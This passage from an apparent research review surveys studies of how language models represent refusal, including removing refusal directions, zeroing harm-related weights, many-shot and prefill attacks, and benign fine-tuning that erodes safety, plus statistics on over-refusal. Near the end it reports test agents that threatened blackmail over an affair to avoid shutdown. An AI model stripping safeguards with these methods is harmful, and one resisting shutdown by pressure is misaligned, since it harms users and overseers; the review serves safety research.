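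*Refuse without Refusal* also provides the most direct evidence that models learn rules about particular words. The researchers chose five words ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot") and trained a separate model for each. In each model's training data, the response opened with a refusal statement only if the harmful request contained that model's word, as about 51 of the 256 requests did. The other responses gave only a rationale.

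They then tested every model on 50 harmless prompts for each word. The Llama models complied with prompts containing their own word 6 to 17 percentage points less often than the other four models did on average. For Mistral, the gap was 11 to 18 points. These harmless prompts can have little in common with the harmful ones except the word, so the word must have contributed to the refusals. But the models still answered many of the prompts that contained their word, so the word made refusal more likely without guaranteeing it.

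Models also refuse fewer harmless requests when their training answers put the explanation before the refusal. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 15 models this way in *Think Before Refusal*. With explanations written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B complied with 96% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 64% when it was trained on refusals without explanations. It remained as safe on harmful prompts.

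Some of the improvement needs no training. When Si and colleagues prompted chat models to reason before answering, compliance with the safe prompts rose from 84% to 94% in Llama 2 7B and from 52% to 68% in the original Gemma 7B. Compliance with the unsafe prompts stayed at 2% or less in both. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the models must already have been able to tell that many of the requests they refused when answering directly were harmless.

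## Is refusal stored as one mechanism or as many separate cases?

Refusals should depend on different parts of the network if a model memorized them one by one, and on many of the same parts if it follows a general rule. Researchers test this by altering a model's activations or weights and checking which of its answers change.

### The refusal direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers record a model's activations h(x) at one layer for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They then subtract one average from the other:

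r = average of h(x) over harmful requests − average of h(x) over harmless requests

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a single direction that controls refusal in the activations of each of 13 open chat models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was removed, and they refused harmless requests, such as one about the health benefits of yoga, when it was added. Refusals of very different requests therefore seemed to depend on one shared mechanism.

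But averaging can hide memorized triggers. Suppose a model has memorized 100 harmful requests. Each request activates its own trigger with a strength of 5, and every trigger turns on the same shared feature, also with a strength of 5. The shared feature adds 5 to the difference between the averages. Each trigger adds only 0.05, because it is active on one request in 100. The resulting direction would point almost exactly along the shared feature and pass both tests, even though the model had memorized every case.

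The averages can also confuse recognizing harm with deciding to refuse, because chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) separates the two, extending a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the directions for harmfulness and refusal were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.16. Pushing the activations of Qwen2.5 14B along its harmfulness direction reversed 33% of its judgments. A similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared under a stricter control, so the causal evidence comes from one model. If the two directions are separate, a model can recognize harm and still not refuse, as seems to happen after compression and in rarer languages.

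### Several directions with similar effects

Later studies found more than one refusal direction per model. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization instead of averages to search for directions that control refusal but have little effect on answers to harmless requests. They found multi-dimensional cones in which every direction controlled refusal. They also found independent directions, where intervening on one left the other unaffected even after later layers had processed the change. Two directions can be at right angles without being independent in this way.

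A model can therefore have several mechanisms for refusing. However, the search selected directions that each control refusal in general, so these mechanisms don't correspond to separate kinds of harm.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 types of refusal, including refusals to assist with crimes, to answer incomplete questions, and to go along with requests that assume the model has a body. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4–0.6, and the safety-related directions were more similar to each other than to the rest.

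Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As the researchers increased a direction's strength, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and in most cases they eventually refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly affected how a model refused. For example, when the researchers added the direction from requests that treat the model as human, its refusals emphasized that it isn't human.

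Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. They found a small core of features common to all the types of refusal and a longer tail of features specific to one or a few types. The features in the tail corresponded to styles and subjects, such as legal disclaimers, and not to individual training requests, so the tail isn't necessarily evidence of memorized cases. But they examined only the position just before the reply begins, when the refusal may already be determined. Memorized triggers would be more likely to appear earlier, while the model is processing the request.

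Refusal may also be more concentrated in some models than in others. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) compared 11 models and concluded that refusal ranges from concentrated to distributed, depending on post-training rather than architecture. *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found distinct clusters of activations in six models and reports that the pattern does depend on architecture.

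### Weights that support harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied weights instead of activations. They asked which weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once it has failed to refuse.

They started with harmful answers to 412 requests, which they obtained from versions of each model whose refusals they had disabled. For every weight W, they calculated a score:

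score = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the loss on the harmful answer, and ∂L/∂W is how fast the loss changes as W increases. The score estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.04 has a score of −0.02, so setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.02 and make the harmful answer less likely. Weights with negative scores therefore support the harmful answer, and the researchers considered only these for removal.

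Some of the weights that support harmful answers also matter for ordinary tasks. To protect those tasks, Orgad and colleagues scored the weights again on 412 harmless examples, this time ignoring the sign, and subtracted one set from the other:

weights to remove = (top weights for harmful answers) − (top weights for harmless tasks)

This left 0.0005–0.001% of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Setting them to zero sharply reduced harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. In one test, the researchers supplied the opening words of a harmful answer and let Llama continue. Its average harmfulness score fell from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell only from 68% to 64%. Setting the same number of random weights of similar size to zero had almost no effect.

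The edit didn't stop every attack. When a prompt began with 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, the edited Llama model still scored 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the original.

Removing the weights found from one category of harmful request substantially reduced harmful answers in almost every other category the researchers tested. Before testing whether weights found from malware requests mattered for privacy violations, for instance, they excluded requests for malware that steals personal data. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably with one another, but almost not at all with the weights for trivia questions.

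The method separated harmful answers cleanly, but it doesn't do this for every ability. When Orgad and colleagues used it to try to remove factual knowledge, the models' trivia accuracy and their ability to write harmful answers declined roughly in proportion.

### The effect of alignment training

Orgad and colleagues found that harmful generation was easier to separate from other abilities in models that had gone through alignment training, which includes safety training. The table shows how much they could reduce harmfulness without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. In both tests, they supplied the start of a harmful answer. In the second, they also disabled refusal, so the model couldn't improve its score just by refusing more.

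| Model | Reduction in harmfulness | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 47.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained only | 18.3% | – |
| Mistral 7B, chat version | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, pretrained only | 37.1% | – |
| OLMo 3 7B, after SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

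Mistral's chat version had learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. Most of the edit's improvement in that model disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal, and so did much of its improvement in OLMo after SFT. But after DPO, the edit still reduced OLMo's harmful answers when the model couldn't refuse. Preference training may therefore reorganize how a model produces harmful answers, as well as teaching it when to refuse.

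The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because each stage of training changes many things at once. The pretrained version of Qwen2.5 14B already showed a 93.5% reduction, possibly because its pretraining data included examples of refusal. Model size also mattered, since the researchers could separate harmful generation from other abilities in the larger Qwen models but not in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

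### Harmful answers are not refusals

These experiments identify weights that a model needs to write harmful answers, not weights that store its refusals. Those weights aren't sufficient on their own, because the model needs the rest of its weights to write anything usable.

The edited models could still refuse, and often refused too much. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. Orgad and colleagues also looked for the weights involved in refusing, in explaining why a request is harmful, and in detecting harmful requests. These three sets of weights barely overlapped with each other or with the weights involved in producing harmful answers.

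They conclude that generating harmful content is separate from understanding it. The edited Llama model could explain why requests were harmful almost as well as before, with an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6. But it labeled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

A model could use the same weights to write about malware and poison but store its refusals of the two separately, so a shared mechanism for writing harmful answers doesn't imply a shared mechanism for refusing. The same method also found shared weights behind emergent misalignment. Removing the weights for harmful answers didn't prevent emergent misalignment, so these two kinds of bad behavior depend on different weights.

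The study does include one direct result about where refusal is located. In all three models, changing only five to seven consecutive layers disrupted refusal as much as changing the whole network. The researchers found no comparably narrow band of layers for harmful generation. This fits the idea that refusal blocks abilities without removing them. Elluru and colleagues found refusal more widely spread in their image-and-text model, but they tested a different kind of intervention.

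### Refusal as a yes-or-no decision

Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose that safety training adds very little to a model. A model that can fulfill a harmful request already has the knowledge and reasoning ability to do so. They propose that safety training only teaches it to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. Since this choice amounts to a yes-or-no classification, a small part of the network should be enough to make it.

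To test this, they fine-tuned Llama models to follow instructions, with and without safety training. They gave each model a harmful request in three versions: alone, followed by the start of a refusal, and followed by the start of a harmful answer. The internal state for the request alone was closer to the state for the refusal version in the safety-trained models, and closer to the state for the harmful-answer version in the others. Li and Kim acknowledge that their hypothesis requires this pattern but isn't proven by it. Any model that usually refuses might show the same pattern, regardless of what it had memorized.

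They also grouped the units of finished chat models by whether safety, ordinary tasks, both or neither depended on them. The table shows the effect of removing different groups from Llama 3 8B.

| Units removed | Share of the model | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.2% | 15.5% |
| Critical only for safety | 1.4% | 57.6% | 86.5% |
| Critical only for ordinary tasks | 6.8% | 44.4% | 20.0% |
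| Redundant | 6.6% | 60.8% | 12.5% |

Removing 1.4% of the model's units made it answer most harmful requests but only modestly damaged its other abilities. Removing nearly five times as many redundant units did no such harm. This is good evidence that refusal depends heavily on a small part of the network.

It doesn't show that the model has learned a general rule. If the units are of roughly average size, 1.4% of an 8-billion-parameter model is more than 100 million weights, enough to store many individual cases. The yes-or-no decision is also compatible with all three accounts of refusal, because the hypothesis describes what the decision produces but not what the model bases it on.

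### How the training method changes the mechanism

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal to pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The methods were ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), a form of preference training.

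The first number in each cell below is the share of harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, that got an unsafe answer. The second is the false refusal rate on XSTest.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
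| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

The refusal directions also differed. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction was strongest in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually stronger through the network after training with reasoning. This may be because a model trained to reason first doesn't settle on an answer until it has written some of its reasoning.

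Nguyen and colleagues also swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to measure how much each component contributed to refusal. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after SFT was an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. After ORPO, the effects were spread over several such blocks. In Gemma, the effects were spread fairly evenly across components after both SFT and ORPO, while in Qwen, feed-forward blocks dominated after every training method. So both architecture and training method matter, and Xu and colleagues probably go too far in dismissing architecture.

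The side effects of adjusting refusal also depended on the model. Strengthening the refusal direction left Gemma's accuracy on general-knowledge questions almost unchanged, but strengthening it enough in Llama reduced accuracy to 0–4%, depending on the training method. Refusal therefore seems more entangled with general abilities in Llama than in Gemma. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods produces refusal that is spread across the network, separable from other abilities and correctable through small edits.

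The training data differed between methods, although the researchers describe the training method as the only thing that varied. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needed paired answers, so it used 11,179 prompts built from the safety data. Some measurements were also unstable. When the researchers ran the same ORPO-trained Gemma model twice, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. The rankings of Gemma's components after SFT and ORPO also varied considerably when the researchers resampled the test prompts.

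The difference between the two kinds of SFT is easier to interpret because both used the same prompts. Including reasoning in the training answers changed the refusal mechanism and reduced false refusals in every model. Memorized requests alone would not explain this difference, since both versions had the same requests to learn.

### One switch, many possible triggers

Evidence from model internals counts against the idea that each refusal is a memorized exception with its own route through the network. It doesn't rule out that models memorize many triggers that all activate the same refusal mechanism.

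To find out whether a model has separate triggers for separate harms, researchers have to trace what activates the refusal direction. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* does this by working backward from the direction to earlier layers. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature represented sexual content. That feature must respond to many requests besides those about hugging, so it looks more like part of a general rule about sexual content than a memorized case. But a single example can't show how common such features are, and a rare harm might have its own trigger.

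Researchers could look for such triggers by adapting Orgad and colleagues' comparison of harm types. They would identify the early features that lead a model to refuse malware requests, then check whether the same features lead it to refuse requests for hate speech or an unusual kind of fraud. Little overlap would suggest separate triggers, though each could still be a general rule for its topic. To detect memorization, they would also have to retrain the model without a particular example and check whether a trigger disappears.

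Del Pinal and colleagues' harassment-only models already limit what memorized triggers can explain, because their safety training couldn't have supplied any for chemical weapons.

Refusal could also be fragile because it relies on a small shared mechanism, even if it is a general rule. If all refusals depend on the same few layers, damage to those layers can weaken every kind of refusal at once, including the most common, whereas memorized exceptions should disappear unevenly.

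## Why does later training erase refusal so easily?

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 8B, which originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 everyday instructions from Alpaca, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery. After the same amount of training on grade-school math problems, it still refused.

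*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal alongside other abilities. The table shows how training on Alpaca affected two chat models. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training a small add-on.

| Model and training | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | General knowledge | Yes-or-no reading questions | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
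| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 6.2% | 68.6% | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 72.6% | 55.4% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 86.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 7.3% | 74.3% | 85.9% | 81.7% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 63.6% | 69.7% | 85.2% | 74.5% |

Training sometimes damaged other abilities too. Training all of Llama's weights on 5,000 examples lowered its general-knowledge score to near the 25% expected from guessing. But after LoRA training on the same data, Llama scored nearly as well as before on general knowledge and gave unsafe answers seven times as often.

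A few unusual training examples don't explain the loss either. Guo and colleagues used each of two existing methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that should interfere least with refusal. Llama still gave unsafe answers to 53% of harmful prompts after training on one set and 67% after training on the other, compared with 76% for random examples.

One explanation, called elasticity, is that safety training uses far less data than pretraining. Another is that stock refusals are an unusual kind of output that a model learns and loses quickly.

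### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to spring back toward their pretrained behavior. Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A program that gives a token probability p can store it in about

−log₂ p bits

A token with a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Learning to predict text better therefore means learning to compress it better.

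In their idealized version, every response is a string of 0s and 1s, and all the responses in a dataset form a branching tree. Each branch has a weight equal to the share of responses that follow it. A model of limited size learns only the top layers of the tree. If it trains on several datasets, it learns their average, weighted by size:

p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller safety data, and D₃ a still smaller dataset that arrives later. The theorem compares how fast the model's fit to the first two datasets changes as D₃ grows:

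change in fit to D₂ ≈ constant × (|D₁| / |D₂|) × change in fit to D₁

The model's fit to each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

Suppose the pretraining data contain 1,000,000 documents, the safety data contain 1,000 of similar length, and the constant is 1. If later training raises the model's loss on the pretraining data by 0.0002 bits per token, it should raise the loss on the safety data by about 0.2 bits per token. Over 20 tokens, these increases make a passage of ordinary text about 0.3% less likely (0.004 bits) and a refusal about one-sixteenth as likely (4 bits).

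### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two consequences of elasticity. The first, called resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained behavior should be harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Imitating an earlier copy gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons.

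On the safety dataset, the backward loss was between 0.3% and 17% lower. A tendency to revert toward pretrained behavior could explain this. Another possible reason is that the later copies had already passed through the earlier state during training, which may have made its answers easier to reproduce.

The second consequence, rebound, is that a model should revert faster the further safety training has moved it. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe responses were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline slowed after the initial drop.

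The spring analogy explains why a model that has moved further should fall faster, but not why it should end up below the others, since all of them should return to the same place.

Rebound also appeared when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, or the reverse, so it isn't specific to safety. It was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The effect of size fits poorly with the exception account, which predicts that larger models should retain refusals better.

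Size had a different effect when the later data were harmless. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on three sets of ordinary instructions. Before this training, the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models both complied with 2–3% of harmful requests. Afterward, the smaller model complied with 23–34% and the larger one with 13–22%.

Extra safety training also had mixed effects in experiments by Guo and colleagues. They trained their two chat models on additional refusals, which reduced unsafe answers to zero, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples from either Alpaca or another instruction dataset, Dolly. Models given 256 extra refusals ended up less safe than models given none in all four combinations of model and dataset, as expected from rebound, but those given 10,000 ended up safer in three of the four.

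### What the elasticity theorem leaves out

Ji and colleagues' theorem is about the volume of data, not what any single example taught. It would apply in the same way to a thousand refusals that taught the model a general rule and a thousand that the model had memorized separately. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity from whole datasets to individual examples.

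The theorem also doesn't account for the content of the later data, which matters. Cao and colleagues trained seven models on 1,600 examples from each of five datasets, with three runs per model on each dataset. Training on Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs, while training on medical exam questions never raised it that much. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that adding random noise to a model's weights can weaken refusal even without new data.

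Some of the assumptions are also hard to accept. The averaging formula describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but in practice a model trains on them one after another and no longer sees the earlier ones. Ji and colleagues also assume that the three datasets are unrelated and that response frequencies in each follow the same Pareto distribution, with a few very common responses and many rare ones. They call this the main limitation of their theory. It seems especially doubtful for safety data, where a large share of the responses can open with the same stock phrase.

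The theorem's direction is a more serious problem. Ji and colleagues measure fit by subtracting the compression rate from a constant, so the measure should rise when compression improves. They prove that it rises for both datasets but interpret the rise as a loss of fit.

In a small example, however, adding a little unrelated data improves the fit to the safety data and worsens only the fit to the pretraining data. The example has 100 times as much pretraining data as safety data, and each response in each dataset is equally likely to be half as common as average or one and a half times as common. In line with the theorem, the fit to the safety data changes 100 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. It improves because the new data even out the response frequencies in the combined data, which come mostly from pretraining and predict the safety data poorly.

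So the theorem doesn't explain why later training erases refusal. The rebound experiments still need an explanation, which may have little to do with the relative sizes of the datasets.

### Refusals as outlier outputs

Zhang and colleagues attribute how easily later training erases refusal to the form of the refusals. They call refusal an "outlier mode", meaning that the model was unlikely to give such a response before safety training and that the response hardly changes with the prompt. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of chat models' responses to ordinary instructions and in more than 20% of their responses to harmful prompts.

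They also measured how strongly different kinds of training answers push on a model's weights. For the same four harmful prompts, they calculated the gradient for the last part of Llama 3 8B, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities. The gradient norm is the overall strength of the push, and the last column compares the push's direction with that of the fixed refusal.

| Training answer | Gradient norm | Loss | Cosine similarity to fixed refusal |
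|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 58.56 | 6.74 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary string | 54.37 | 7.09 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 26.22 | 4.30 | 0.23 |
| Natural response to each prompt | 7.34 | 1.23 | −0.05 |

If the loss is averaged per token, as is usual, the model gave a typical token of the fixed refusal a probability of about 0.12%, compared with about 29% for a typical token of a natural response. The fixed refusal was therefore almost as unlikely under the model as an arbitrary string. Unlikely answers generally produce large gradients, so the gradient norms add little information beyond the losses. The norms help explain why a model learns a fixed refusal quickly, but not why it loses it quickly.

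The retention experiments test that directly. Zhang and colleagues trained three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, and varied the answers to the harmful ones. "Hard" refusals came from a list of fixed sentences. "Chat model" answers were the usual responses of a chat model from the same family. For the "natural" answers, the researchers told the chat model to analyze why the request was harmful and respond accordingly. Two of the chat models kept giving stock refusals, so the researchers first weakened those models' tendency to refuse.

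They then trained every model on another 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows how often harmful prompts drew a harmful response before and after this training, and how much of the original share of safe responses remained.

| Model | Safety answers | Harmful before | Harmful after | Safe share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hard | 49% | 75% | 50% |
| | Chat model | 47% | 64% | 68% |
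| | Natural | 29% | 59% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | Hard | 24% | 87% | 18% |
| | Chat model | 18% | 73% | 33% |
| | Natural | 11% | 70% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | Hard | 42% | 80% | 35% |
| | Chat model | 38% | 69% | 50% |
| | Natural | 35% | 61% | 61% |

The models with natural answers were the safest both before and after the later training, so part of their final advantage came from starting safer. In Qwen, the harmful rate rose by 30 percentage points with natural answers and by 26 with hard refusals. Natural answers preserved a larger share of the original safe responses than hard refusals did in all three models, but their advantage over ordinary chat-model answers on this measure was clear only in Llama.

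Natural answers didn't make refusal durable. After further training on 7,473 math problems, Llama's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 61% to 16% with hard refusals and from 68% to 34% with natural answers. Math training did much less damage in most of the models Cao and colleagues tested, but those were finished chat models with more thorough safety training, and they were trained on fewer math problems.

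It is also unclear which feature of the natural answers helped, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The answers for Llama averaged 117 words, compared with 36 when the researchers didn't first weaken the chat model's refusals. They were also more varied, more closely tied to the request and more likely under the original model. Across models and answer types, the correlation between how unlikely a model's safety answers were and how much safety it later lost was only 0.28.

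### Memorized words, general trigger

A model trained on 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with the same refusal, has to learn both what to say and when to say it. It learns the refusal word for word, but Zhang and colleagues found that it also gives that response to new harmful prompts, even when the sentence is arbitrary. The model may therefore memorize the wording but learn a general rule for when to use it.

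The claim that refusals are memorized exceptions is about what triggers a refusal. By Feldman's measure, a refusal of a new prompt isn't memorized, even if the model recites its wording from training. So if later training quickly erases stock refusals, that is weak evidence that the model stored separate cases. The trigger could still be a rule based on surface features of the prompt.

A model that loses its stock refusal could still decline in other words. The outlier explanation therefore works only if the most likely alternative to that refusal is a helpful answer. That seems plausible if the model has learned only one way to refuse.

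Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a reason why repetitive refusals might rebound more. They divide the effect of a training step into a pull from the new data and a rebound that depends on the model's current outputs. In the simplest case, where training on one token directly affects only that token's score, the rebound is:

rebound = −P(refuse) × C(refusals) + P(comply) × C(helpful answers)

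C measures how concentrated the next-token probabilities are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, given that the model goes on to refuse or to comply. A negative rebound pushes the model toward compliance.

For example, a model might refuse a harmful request 95% of the time, and its helpful answers might start with any of 100 equally likely tokens. If all its refusals start with the same token, C(refusals) is 1 and the rebound is about −0.95. If they start with any of 20 equally likely tokens, C(refusals) is 0.05 and the rebound is about −0.05. In either case, the pull from the new data could strengthen or offset the rebound.

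The formula works in both directions, so a model that almost always complies has a positive rebound, toward refusal. This fits Ji and colleagues' finding that rebound also occurred when they reversed the order of the film reviews, and the formula doesn't require any pull from the pretraining data. When Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of the safety data, the changes they saw were consistent with stronger rebound for less diverse outputs. In real models, though, training on one prompt also affects related prompts and tokens, so the formula is only a rough guide.

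### Harmfulness information that outlasts refusal

A fine-tuned model might stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still does but doesn't act on the difference. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations in three code-writing models. After training on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, the models complied with 97–98% of harmful cybersecurity requests. The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

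In the later layers, the probes had an AUC above 0.97. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. But Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each model. A new probe can detect information that has been moved or reorganized, so the result doesn't show that the original representation survived.

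Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by training probes on the original chat models and applying them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at the last token of the request and again slightly later, after the fixed markers that signal the start of the model's answer.

At the end of the request, the original probes still had an AUC of at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side. The table shows the median share of the original distance between the two groups that remained. "Weakened" means that compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

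| Reading | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, end of request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Harmfulness, just before answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, end of request, new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Harmfulness, just before answer, new sources | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Request length, just before answer | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The last row is a control. Fine-tuning also disturbed information about the length of the request, so some of the change just before the answer is unrelated to harm. But the harmfulness reading followed refusal much more closely. The remaining distance was smaller where compliance had risen more, with a correlation of −0.87.

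The same pattern appeared among individual requests. On the scale used here, 0 is the original average for harmless requests and 1 is the original average for harmful ones. Just before the answer, the median score was 0.39 for harmful requests that models answered and 0.62 for those they still refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones still scored 0.95. One of the answered requests asked Llama for tools to collect email addresses from websites. After Llama was trained on Alpaca, the request's score rose slightly at the end of the request, from 0.84 to 0.90, but fell from 0.65 to 0.01 just before the answer, and the model supplied a list.

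So the models kept information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones but used it less when answering. Compressed models and models prompted in rarer languages seem to fail similarly. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change before the answer causes the loss of refusal, because probes show only what information is present.

The probes also don't show that the models have a concept of harm. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could partly rely on differences in topic or style. On requests from new sources, the original models' AUC fell to 0.83–0.96, and it was only 0.67–0.93 when the harmless requests were OR-Bench-Hard prompts, which look harmful. Zhang and colleagues' probes separated harmful from ordinary prompts with about 99.7% accuracy even in a pretrained model with no safety training. Information that was there before safety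 training could easily remain after later training removes refusal.

### Where the link breaks, and how easily it returns

Guo and colleagues also conclude that later training breaks the link between recognizing harm and refusing, and they place the break near the end of the network. When they copied the final layer's activation at the point where the answer begins from a safety-trained model into its fine-tuned version, they restored 97% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. However, a model computes its next word almost directly from that activation, so copying it should restore the preference no matter which layer the change began in. Cao and colleagues found that models that kept refusal and models that lost it started to diverge much earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

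Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive correct answers were to changes in the weights. For refusals, a single direction in each part of the network accounted for about 49% of the measured sensitivity on average, compared with 27% for science questions. They take this as a sign that refusal relies on a narrow mechanism. Some of the apparent fragility may instead come from the target answers, since explicit refusals resemble one another far more than answers to science questions do.

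Retraining quickly restored refusal. After the 100 harmless examples weakened it, ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to zero in both model families. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Huang and colleagues also found that models relearned safe behavior faster than they had first learned it. Ten examples can't replace hundreds of separately stored cases, so later training can't have erased refusal by deleting such cases one by one. But the retrained models may have become too cautious. Guo and colleagues checked other abilities with exam-style questions, which wouldn't reveal false refusals.

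Starting the reply with "I'm sorry", without any retraining, lowered unsafe answers from 86% to 35% in the Llama model with 256 extra refusals, and from 60% to 2% in the one with 10,000. Guo and colleagues argue that the models must have kept the knowledge needed to refuse, since the phrase adds no knowledge about safety. But an apology usually leads into a refusal in ordinary text too, so a model could complete the refusal without recognizing that the request is harmful.

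Memorized triggers could also survive later training and start working again once a few examples restore their shared link to refusal. To test this, researchers could retrain the model to refuse using ten examples, all about fraud, then check which other refusals return. If the model again refused requests for malware and hate speech but still helped with rare kinds of harm, that would lend some support to the exception account. The test should also include harmless questions about the same subjects, in case the model had simply begun to refuse everything.

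## Do models generalize better when they are trained on reasons?

The content of a model's training answers may affect whether it learns a general rule or a set of separate cases. Training on rationales instead of stock refusals led to fewer false refusals, and training on natural responses made safe behavior somewhat more durable. Developers have tried similar ideas on other safety behaviors, such as honesty and good behavior as an agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as an email account.

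Developers can't easily teach an agent to behave well by listing what it should refuse. A harmful request usually comes from the user, and the model can decline it in its first sentence. But an agent may come across a chance to do harm in the middle of an ordinary task, when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

### Dilemmas and advice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that misbehave in fictional dilemmas. In one of three tests, a model reads in company emails that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. In the other two tests, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

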